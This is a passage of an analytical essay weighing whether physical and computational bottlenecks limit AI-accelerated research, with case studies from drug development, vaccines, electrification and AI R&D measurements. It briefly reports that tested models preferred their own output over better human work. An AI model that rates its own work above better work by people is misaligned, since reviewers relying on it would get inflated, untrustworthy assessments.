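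The simplest reading is that missing structures were holding back some basic research but were not the main obstacle to new drugs. But the 15 to 40% is a difference between two groups of proteins, so part of it may come from researchers switching from one group to the other, which changes the direction of research but not its pace. Little-studied proteins may also need more years of basic research before anyone would start a drug project on them, and until then a slow effect on drugs will look the same as no effect.

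Economists rarely find a case this clear, because it requires a sudden change, a similar group that the change didn't affect, and records that extend to the final product. Most AI tools improve gradually, and the laboratories that adopt them early differ from the rest in other ways.

A November 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student seemed to be such a study of materials research, but its figures can't be used as evidence. It described an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to the news site The Decoder, it reported that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. If later stages were holding the company back, one would expect gains to shrink like this towards the finished product. But in May 2025 MIT published *Assuring an accurate research record*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor,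 both thanked in the paper, said they had no confidence in its data.

### Task lists, indicators and benchmarks

Researchers can also list the tasks in a field and track which of them AI can do. They have taken this furthest for AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than 60 tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems. It is named after O\*NET, a US database of the tasks in about 1,000 jobs. Each task has a rating from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction.

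The list is meant to counter what Epoch AI calls streetlighting, the habit of extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. It comes with the caveats that its ratings are subjective, that new tasks may appear, and that AI may make progress by routes that don't resemble human research. The list is also less useful for finding a limiting step because it doesn't record how long the tasks take or which ones depend on others. Even if AI scored 5 on all but one task, the remaining task could still take up most of the time.

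Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on the same subject in July 2025. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, sort its proposed indicators into three groups:

- broad abilities, such as completing tasks that take people a long time or that have no clear measure of success
- scores on tests of AI research tasks, from writing code to setting the direction of a research programme
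- signs inside AI companies, such as how they divide their research spending and how large the tasks are that they hand to AI

The abilities and test scores may give early warning, but they can be a poor guide to real work. The signs from companies describe real work, but they tend to arrive late and firms often keep them secret.

For bottlenecks, the relevant company sign from Toner and colleagues is whether people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. In the workshop's "expanding pie" model, progress keeps creating new human tasks, so a list of those tasks drawn up today would understate how much work people will still have to do later.

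Toner and colleagues doubt that better data will settle the argument about AI research. People who expect fast progress can dismiss a bottleneck as a temporary software flaw, while people who expect slow progress can say that AI has only taken over the easy tasks. Physical steps leave less room for such disagreement because, if someone kept records, we can check whether the typical trial of a new alloy got shorter between two dates.

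The workshop rated researchers' own impressions as valuable and easy to collect. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports some impressions of this kind. In the 16 interviews that touched on possible limits, computing power came up in 11 and data in five, while two participants said the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. These counts show which limits researchers think about, but not how much faster they would work with twice the computing power.

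To answer that kind of question, Jones wants tests that start from a desired result, list the tasks it requires, and compare how much AI and people get done per dollar on each. His example is PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Its designers split the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and the best system at the time managed 21% of them. With the costs added, an analyst could calculate what share of the tasks a laboratory should give to AI and how large AI's advantage is on each.

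An average score on these tasks can hide a bottleneck, so researchers would also need to know θ for the field. Jones would estimate it with the experiments on individual tasks mentioned earlier. Those experiments are practical for software, but for a battery, each trial would require building and testing a real one, so they would take about as long as the slow step they are meant to measure.

### Missing timings and moving limits

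The most useful evidence would be how long projects spent in each stage before and after their teams adopted AI, compared with projects at similar teams that didn't adopt it. A good record would separate working time from waiting time and include how many candidates passed each stage and why the others failed. The totals in the Vienna survey are far less detailed.

Outsiders depend on AI companies for disclosures that Toner and colleagues describe as patchy and voluntary. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including software that would automatically log how researchers divide their time, but somebody still has to develop the software and deal with the privacy concerns. Neither proposal covers drug companies or aircraft makers, which probably have most of the dates in their own files and little reason to publish them.

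A single set of timings would also go out of date, because once the limiting step is sped up enough, another step becomes the limiting one. If the company in the nine-year example halves its testing time, testing's coefficient falls from 0.56 to 0.38. Once testing takes less than two years, design has the highest coefficient.

Angermayr, van der Woude and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring metabolic engineering design principles for the photosynthetic production of lactic acid*, measured such a shift in bacteria that live on light and carbon dioxide. They added an enzyme that turns one of the cell's ordinary products into lactic acid. In the strain with the least of this enzyme, its control coefficient was 0.99, so a small increase in the enzyme raised lactic acid production almost proportionally. The coefficient was down to 0.50 in the strain with the most enzyme.

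The team then boosted the step before the final one. This made little difference in bacteria that were still short of the final enzyme, but raised lactic acid output about fivefold in bacteria that had plenty of it. A test in only the first kind of bacteria would have made the earlier step look unimportant. Similarly, AlphaFold's structures may do little for drug development now but much more once some later step becomes easier.

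## What earlier technologies show

AlphaFold's predictions have been free for about five years, a short time in drug development. But several industries made one stage of their work far cheaper or faster decades ago, so we can check whether more finished products followed and what held them up next.

### Better tools and costlier drugs

Drug researchers acquired much better tools between 1950 and 2010. DNA sequencing, computational chemistry and machines that screen large collections of compounds came into wide use, and many of these tools became orders of magnitude cheaper. Over the same period, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved roughly every nine years, falling about a hundredfold in total. In 2012, Jack Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore"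 backwards because Moore's law describes the rapid improvement of computer chips.

Drug approvals held at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010 while spending per drug kept rising, according to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Eroom's law is therefore about cost, and it doesn't show that each drug took longer to develop.

Amdahl's law can explain why slow trials would limit the gains from cheap screening, but not why drugs became more expensive to develop, because speeding up one stage never makes the whole process more expensive. If screening had become free and nothing else had changed, drugs would have become slightly cheaper to develop. Either something else got much worse, or the new tools were less useful than they looked. Scannell and Bosley (2016) reach the same two possibilities in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, and add that drugs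 were more likely to fail in clinical development than in the 1970s.

Several of Scannell's explanations have little to do with tools. A new drug has to compete with a growing stock of old ones that still work and become cheap once their patents expire. He calls this the "better than the Beatles" problem, as if every new band had to outsell the Beatles while the Beatles' records were nearly free. Generic drugs have gone from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% now, so companies have moved towards diseases that earlier research failed to treat. Regulators also became more cautious after the thalidomide scandal, and companies got used to solving problems by adding money and staff. Part of the fall therefore comes from things most patients would want to keep, such as cheap antibiotics and stricter trials than those of the 1950s.

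Scannell also blamed a "brute-force bias": companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances in people. His later work focuses on predictive validity, which is how closely a laboratory test's ranking of drugs matches their ranking by patients' results.

Suppose a company tests some candidate drugs and picks the top scorer. Test scores and the drugs' true quality both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.2, where 0 means the test ranks drugs no better than chance and 1 means it ranks them perfectly.

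| Candidates tested | Correlation with results in patients | Average quality of the pick (standard deviations above typical) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

Testing a hundred times as many candidates helps about as much as raising the correlation by 0.1. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* (2026), Scannell broadly agreed with a similar figure that Lubroth put to him. He said that training AI on data from poor biological models just produces more wrong answers per second.

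The drug industry also tends to stop using its best tests. A good animal model of high blood pressure leads to good drugs, which eventually become cheap generics, and companies then have little reason to keep working on high blood pressure. They are left with diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the animal models are poor.

Older methods sometimes gave more information per experiment. Scannell recalls hearing that in the early 1970s James Black's team optimised drugs against stomach acid partly by testing them in live animals, so it could measure acid, side effects and how the drug moved through the body at the same time. Each round of tests was slow and covered very few compounds. Later companies often began by looking for the compound that bound most tightly to one protein, and discovered its other faults too late to fix them.

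The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* instead mainly blames the rising cost of trials. It cites a 2024 report for the US health department in which clinical trials and post-approval studies account for most of the out-of-pocket cost of developing a drug, and laboratory research for only 7%. Those shares describe one moment, so they can't show what drove a rise over 60 years. A better clue comes from a founder of the drug company Regeneron, who recalls that a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and says it can now cost up to $500,000. But these are one executive's figures, and the second is a maximum. The two explanations also overlap, because a company with poor laboratory tests spends much of its trial budget on drugs that don't work.

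The decline in approvals per dollar stopped around 2010. The Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* counts 60% more approvals in 2010–2019 than in the decade before, and BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026) counts 56 new drugs approved by the FDA in 2025. But spending grew too, and Scannell told Lubroth that approvals per dollar have been roughly flat since 2010. The Century of Biology cites him as showing that the decline has continued, which doesn't match his account. At large companies, costs are still rising. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025.

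Genetics is part of the reason for the change. When a fault in a single gene causes a disease, researchers can build a model that predicts results in patients fairly well, and many of the newer approvals are for rare diseases of this kind. Each of those drugs can help fewer people, so the approval count overstates the recovery. Still, a better research tool did lead to more finished drugs, because poor prediction had been holding them back and the tool improved it.

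### The genome, early but unfinished

Researchers in the Human Genome Project aimed from the start to speed up their slow step, reading DNA. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the genome mapped in the final two years.

The Human Genome Project finished early, but it is much less certain that it cost less than planned. It began in 1990 with a deadline at the end of 2005 and finished in April 2003, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the announcement by NHGRI, the US institute that led the American part. The announcement puts the cost at $2.7 billion against a planned $3 billion, both in 1991 dollars. But a later NHGRI fact sheet, *Human Genome Project*, explains that precise accounting was difficult, especially across several countries,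 and that most people consider the original $3 billion close to the real cost.

The claim about the final two years depends on whether a draft counts as mapped. By June 2000, almost three years before the project ended, the consortium had a draft covering 90% of the gene-containing part of the genome. But the draft had about 150,000 gaps, and only 28% of it was finished.

Sequencing became much faster. The Department of Energy's *Research Goals* gives a target of 500 million finished letters a year at under 25 cents each. By November 2002, the project could produce more than 1,400 million a year at under 9 cents each. Three billion letters would take six years at the target rate and just over two at the rate the project reached.

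Researchers managed this with the same basic method, Sanger sequencing, which they improved through a series of inventions. They concentrated the work in a few large centres and agreed in 1996 to release new sequences automatically, so nobody had to wait for a journal to publish them. The task suited this approach because it meant repeating the same operation a huge number of times, and many laboratories could work on different stretches of DNA at once.

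The 2003 sequence of the human genome covered 92% of it. Much of the rest was so repetitive that the available machines couldn't read it reliably, and running more of them didn't help. Another consortium completed the genome in March 2022, using new technology.

After the Human Genome Project sequenced the genome, scientists still had to work out what each disease gene did and whether a drug could make use of it. They knew of more than 1,400 such genes by the project's end, up from fewer than 100 when it began. Yet drug approvals per dollar kept falling until about 2010. This might just be the normal delay between a discovery and a drug, since the genetic advances behind the newer treatments for rare diseases also needed time. But genetics has done much less to produce good models of common diseases than of rare ones, because single genes matter less in common diseases.

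### A vaccine in a year

In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. The FDA authorised the vaccine that December. Vaccines normally take ten years or more to develop, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Even on Moderna's much shorter schedule, designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only days out of about eleven months.

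Most of the time saved came from how companies and the government organised the remaining steps. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes the US programme, which supported six vaccine candidates and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Vaccine trials run from a phase 1 safety test, usually in fewer than 100 volunteers, to a phase 3 test in thousands.

| Step | Normal practice | Covid-19 vaccines |
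|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before trials in people | Partly alongside them, or drawn from similar vaccines |
| Review between phases 2 and 3 | About 6 months at one company | 3 weeks at the same company |
| Order of trial phases | Mostly one after another | Phase 3 began before phase 1 had finished |
| Large-scale production | After trials | During trials |
| Safety follow-up | At least 6 months for a full licence | A median of 2 months for emergency use |

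A company that starts production early has to throw the doses away if the vaccine fails. The US health department's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* argued that starting early raised the financial risk but not the risk to patients, since companies still carried out the steps. This is mostly right, because the government paid for stages to overlap, not for any single stage to run faster. But companies did postpone some questions. One told GAO that it had no time to find the lowest effective dose and might be giving people more vaccine than they needed when vaccine was scarce.

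Money couldn't remove other delays. All six companies gave their vaccines to a small number of people before starting large trials. Moderna's two doses had to be four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted about two months of follow-up because most side effects appear within six weeks. That adds up to about three months. Researchers also had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the virus to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. The pandemic shortened this wait, and a trial against a rare infection would have taken far longer.

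Production then became the limit. The programme aimed for 300 million doses. By the end of January 2021, the two companies with authorised vaccines had released 63.7 million, about a third of what they were due to deliver by the end of March. Supplies that used to ship within a week took 4 to 12 weeks to arrive. There weren't enough factories to put finished vaccine into vials, and skilled staff were hard to find. (The military lent quality-control staff to two plants.)

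Developing COVID-19 vaccines in about one year instead of ten matches the tenfold speed-up that Amodei forecasts for biology, but the one-year figure overstates the acceleration because it leaves out earlier work. Companies had worked for years on the underlying technologies, and one had already done more than ten animal safety studies. The same money and urgency also didn't speed up every vaccine equally. In January 2021, the Sanofi and GSK vaccine had completed only the early stages of testing.

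### Factories built around a steam engine

Electric power reached factories long before it made much difference to industry as a whole. By 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery and 3% of homes had electric light. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!) takes these figures from a 1990 article by the economist Paul David, who made electrification the standard example of a slow industrial revolution. Devine (1983) found that electric motors supplied about 78% of the power driving machinery by 1929, which was 45 years after a factory first used one.

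Productivity followed a similar course. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes about three decades in which American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

David and Wright attribute the delay largely to factory layout. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often used each one to turn a section of the old shafting, so the machines stayed where they were. In the 1920s, firms building new plants could give every machine its own motor. They no longer needed heavy shafts or strong walls to hold them, so they could build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order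 of the work. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant.

Few owners wanted to scrap a working factory to get these advantages. Electricity from large power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because individual towns no longer regulated utilities. Conditions in the 1920s also favoured investment, and wages had risen sharply after the United States restricted immigration, so firms had more reason to reorganise the work. David and Wright think the productivity surge came from the motor combined with these conditions.

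More recent studies cast doubt on part of this account. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) found that electricity raised output per worker quickly and that organisational changes followed soon after. It used data from 1890 to 1940 to compare industries with different energy needs in places nearer to and farther from early hydroelectric power. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) studied individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, and found that those that electrified raised their productivity and output compared with those that didn't.

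These results are consistent with the national figures. If each factory gained soon after it electrified but most waited to electrify, the country would still have gained slowly. The delay would then have come more from the cost of power and the long life of old plants than from a failure to understand what motors could do.

Scannell told Lubroth that many "AI-native" biotech companies may be putting an electric engine into a steam-age factory, and that nobody yet knows what the redesigned factory will look like. AI might well help to find a better design if that is what is missing, but a better design would not have persuaded a factory owner in 1905 to demolish a profitable building.

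### Rockets on paper

Spaceflight gives the clearest case of theory running ahead of machines. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an argument that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. It rests on an equation:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the final mass is what remains after the fuel has burned. A low orbit requires a speed of about 8 kilometres a second. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen produce an exhaust speed of roughly 4 kilometres a second, so the rocket must weigh about 7 times as much full as empty. With gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometre a second, that ratio would have to be almost 3,000. Tsiolkovsky could rule out gunpowder without a test launch, which is the kind of shortcut that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

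A rocket first reached space 41 years after the rocket equation was published, as Epoch AI notes. Engineers still had to work out how to pump very cold liquids into a burning chamber and keep a rocket pointing the right way, and they learned much of this from failed launches. But people weren't working hard on the problem for most of those 41 years. The German army began to fund rocket development in the early 1930s, and with serious money the engineering took little more than a decade. The army's V-2 reached space in 1944.

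In 1945, the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed placing three relay stations at fixed positions above the equator, which together could carry radio, television and telephone signals almost everywhere. This was about 19 years before a communications satellite reached that orbit. Clarke was right about the orbit but imagined stations with crews on board, because the radio equipment of the time needed people to maintain it. His plan also needed rockets powerful enough to reach that orbit, which did not yet exist, so thinking of it earlier would not have brought the first such satellite any sooner.

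### How much weight the record can bear

These cases are a poor sample because they became famous for being surprising. People remember Tsiolkovsky and Clarke because they were right, and have forgotten the many theorists whose machines never worked. The waiting times also measure different things. The 41 years run from an equation to a single flight, while the 45 years for electric motors run from their first use in a factory until they drove most machinery. Averaging such figures would be of little use in predicting how long the next invention will take. A better estimate would require listing inventions as they appeared, including the failures, and recording when, if ever, each came into wide use.

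AI also differs from all the tools in these cases. A sequencing machine couldn't choose which gene to study, and a motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. People had to do that thinking, and AI may be able to do it much faster. Its effect on development could therefore differ from that of earlier technologies.

But drug companies had human intelligence throughout, and they paid for much more of it over time. By 2019 the industry was spending about ten times as much on research each year as in the 1980s, after inflation, according to CBO. If more thinking could easily get around poor disease models, one might expect to see some sign of it from that extra spending.

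Scannell's account of the incentives weakens this objection. Once a company that paid for a better disease model publishes its first results in patients, competitors learn which biological mechanism works and can copy the idea without having paid for the model. Academics get little credit for checking whether a mouse model is any good. The industry may have failed to improve its models partly because hardly anyone had a reason to try. AI could make better models much cheaper to develop, but competitors could still copy the ideas that come from them.

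The strongest historical evidence for DeBardeleben's side is that decades of cheaper chemistry and screening did not make drugs cheaper to develop. The genome and vaccine projects support Amodei's view that a determined effort can greatly shorten physical work. In both cases, though, researchers knew exactly what they wanted to make and could quickly tell whether they had succeeded, while those working on Alzheimer's disease had neither advantage.

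The vaccine effort would also be difficult to repeat across a whole field, because a government can't prioritize every medicine at once. Most vaccine factories were already busy before the pandemic, and GAO reports that companies had to build new capacity or take it from other products.

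## Mathematics, software and AI research, where little or nothing physical is needed

Mathematicians don't need to build factories or follow patients. Software developers need only computers, which most firms already own, and AI researchers need many more of them. If laboratories, clinics and factories are what hold research back, these three fields should be speeding up more than any others, and whatever still slows them must have a different cause.

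### Mathematics

The degree-diameter problem is to find the largest network in which each point links to at most a given number of others and can reach any other within a given number of steps. With three links per point and two steps, the largest network has ten points. For most larger cases nobody knows the answer, so mathematicians keep a public table of the largest network found for each of 126 combinations of these two limits.

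DeBardeleben counts 192 replaced records in the table's log for 2026 up to 7 October, spread across 80 of the 126 combinations. At most 80 of these records, one per combination, beat a record from an earlier year, so at least 112 beat one set in 2026. The log is incomplete for earlier years, and DeBardeleben doesn't claim that AI caused the burst, though it came just as AI systems for this kind of search arrived. Each new record counts once, whether it adds one point or a thousand.

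A computer can check a proposed network almost at once by counting its links and steps, so a program can try thousands without supervision. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies the same method to a range of problems. A language model rewrites a piece of code, an automatic test scores the result, and the score guides the next attempt. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

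Proofs need a different kind of check because an argument can't be scored. A mathematician or an AI model can write a proof in the language Lean, in enough detail for a program to confirm every step. In some of OpenAI's work, AI agents could use Lean to find gaps in a proof before any person read it.

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and released 722 manuscripts from this work in October 2026. The model solved or made progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. An average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so a single copy would have taken about 47 days to produce all 372, not counting failed attempts. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about the proof language Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error,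 Retraction Watch reported.

That leaves roughly 400 manuscripts without such code. If each took an expert a week to check, one person would need about eight years to check them all. Many experts could share the work, but each manuscript needs someone who knows its area of mathematics. AI could also reduce the backlog by converting more of the proofs into Lean.

After Lean has checked a proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, and anyone who wants to use the idea elsewhere has to understand it. This limits how fast mathematicians can absorb the results, but it needn't limit how fast AI produces them, because a model can build on a checked theorem that no person has read.

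The model also began with thousands of questions that people had already posed, so the 722 manuscripts provide little evidence of how well AI chooses which questions to ask next.

### From code to released software

Commercial software lacks the decisive check that mathematics has, because a program can pass every automatic test and still be useless to the people who ordered it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, doubled per developer. The share that the firm later reversed didn't rise, which suggests that the extra changes worked about as well as the old ones. But developers told to double their output can split one change into two, and the number of pull requests doesn't show whether customers got a better product.

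According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

At the top of the range, a 180% increase in coding, developers do 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release takes about twice as much coding as before. Amdahl's law would give the same increase in releases if coding had originally taken 36% of the time needed for a release. On that assumption, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%.

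Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has an argument that helps to interpret such numbers. Suppose developers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every product needs the two in fixed proportion. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many products. They would then need twice as much code, and any more would be wasted. A much larger increase in code therefore means either that some of it is waste or that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. (Kwa uses the argument to estimate how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.)

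One explanation for the extra code, from the discussion of Kwa's post on the forum LessWrong, is that teams can now try out more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. If so, developers were mainly short of good ideas, and easier coding only reduces the effort of discovering that an idea is bad.

Before a release, somebody also has to review each code change and fit it into the rest of the product, and automatic tests are a poor substitute for this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that project maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass a standard coding test. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar gap in METR's own tests. The tasks are much tidier than paid work, and AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge the whole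 result instead of running an automatic check.

Reviewing and choosing ideas are cognitive work, so better AI could speed them up too. The flat downloads are harder for AI to change because people have limited time to try new software.

### How fast AI research is moving

AI companies use their own models for research, so they can put an improvement to work in that research right away. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 days of work for each day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less time than the staff worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000.

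The 3.1 days are running time, so an agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still counts as a full day's work. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the agents' successes. Only a tiny part of the agents' output was high-level planning. Computing power has also grown a lot since 2025, which may partly explain the record number of experiments per researcher.

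One bottleneck at OpenAI, fixing broken experiments, seems to have nearly disappeared. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with this. Agents turned out to be very good at it, attendance fell, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

METR looked for an effect on the models themselves. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) and notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

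The estimate comes mainly from an index of test scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate is sensitive to method. Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance.

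In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If that were accurate and overall progress only doubled, Amdahl's law would imply that the work AI sped up had originally taken about 55% of the time. People may also be poor judges of their own productivity, and those with access to the best model may not be typical.

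METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

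### Whether thinking is abundant yet

DeBardeleben assumes that thinking is abundant, and AI is getting close to making that true for tasks with clear answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) track the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. This length is doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

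Epoch AI got a less impressive result when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of test scores, but when staff graded the work by hand, Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher.

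On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious fault in a system meant to review research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that large gaps remained in the company's models' judgement about which goals to pursue.

The ability to carry out well-defined tasks is therefore becoming abundant faster than the judgement needed to define them. This also matters for the physical fields. If a chemistry laboratory adopts AI and makes discoveries no faster, the cause may be that experiments are slow, or that the AI isn't yet good at choosing them.

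### Whether computing power will cap AI research

Even AI with excellent judgement would have to run experiments to improve AI, which mostly means training models and seeing how they perform. That takes computing power, which is in high demand, and chips and power plants are slow to build. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure systems, and their share of the computing power used for one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used about 85% of the freed computing power for other models, so they evidently had other experiments waiting.

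In Epoch AI's economic version of the objection, adding AI researchers while computing power stays fixed must eventually stop helping if thinking and experiments are complementary (the substitution parameter, θ, is below zero). A study of American manufacturing implies a θ of about −0.4 between labour and capital. Epoch AI argues that a similar value for AI research would end a self-reinforcing acceleration before it got far.

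Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, answered this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He first calculated how much faster AI software could improve if thinking and computing power counted equally and only thinking increased. The last column below gives his upper limits, and the other two give the results of the same formula for smaller increases in thinking.

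| θ | 4 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as fast | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 1.9 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |

If a day of an agent's work is worth a day of a researcher's, OpenAI's figure of 3.1 means that AI has roughly quadrupled the amount of thinking done there. The formula then predicts a speed-up of 1.6 to 2 times for every θ in the table. METR's estimate for Anthropic is far too uncertain to distinguish between these predictions, so today's acceleration is consistent with a ceiling slightly above the current speed-up or with no ceiling.

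Davidson thinks θ is probably between −0.2 and 0 in AI research. The factory studies typically compare labour-to-capital ratios that differ about twofold, and he doubts anyone can extrapolate from them to a thousandfold increase. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Over longer periods, economists find θ closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise production to suit what they have plenty of. American factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, but Davidson suggests fast-thinking AI might reorganise its own research in days or weeks.

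Davidson's most important argument is that computing power matters only because researchers need it to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments on models close in size to the largest ones are informative, and that these need more computing power as the largest models grow. Davidson answers that companies can probably run fewer such experiments than a decade ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power, yet algorithms kept improving.

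In the comments, Greenblatt adds that computing power for experiments grew about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of researchers grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If θ were far below zero, the relative shortage of researchers would have made more chips hardly useful, and companies would have stopped buying them. Davidson finds this persuasive against the simple version of the objection, but weaker against the version about large experiments, whose number hasn't grown in the same way.

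Davidson's range for θ, from −0.2 to 0, still leaves the pace of research uncertain. He expects the choice of value to make little difference in the early stages, but with 1,000 times the thinking, −0.2 gives 10 times the pace and 0 gives 32 times. He rejects lower values partly on judgment rather than measurement, because the ceilings they imply seem implausible to him after talking to AI researchers. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, with no new hardware, at 10 to 40%.

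### Returns to research effort

Even if computing power turned out not to matter, AI research could slow down as the easy ideas ran out. Economists use a number called r, the returns to research effort, to compare this effect with the growth of the research workforce. If AI does all the research and r is above 1, each improvement adds enough AI researchers to make the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows.

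Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research, and Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They use the same kind of growth formula as MacAskill and Moorhouse, in which r is λ divided by β. MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponents for technology as a whole give an r of only about 0.3, so AI research would have to yield unusually high returns for the higher estimates to be right.

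If it is, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling in the quality of AI software would raise the pace of progress by about 31%, based on averages over the three subfields (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01). Each doubling would then take only 76% as long as the one before. The first would take 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI would be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

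The estimates of r are very uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90% intervals extend well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. Chan and colleagues also warn that computing power grew rapidly over the period studied, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from more chips. The average λ is above 1, which is a reason to suspect this, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's λ of 0.75 and the same β, r would be 0.74, and the acceleration would die out.

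On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the number of people publishing in a field, which could push the result either way.

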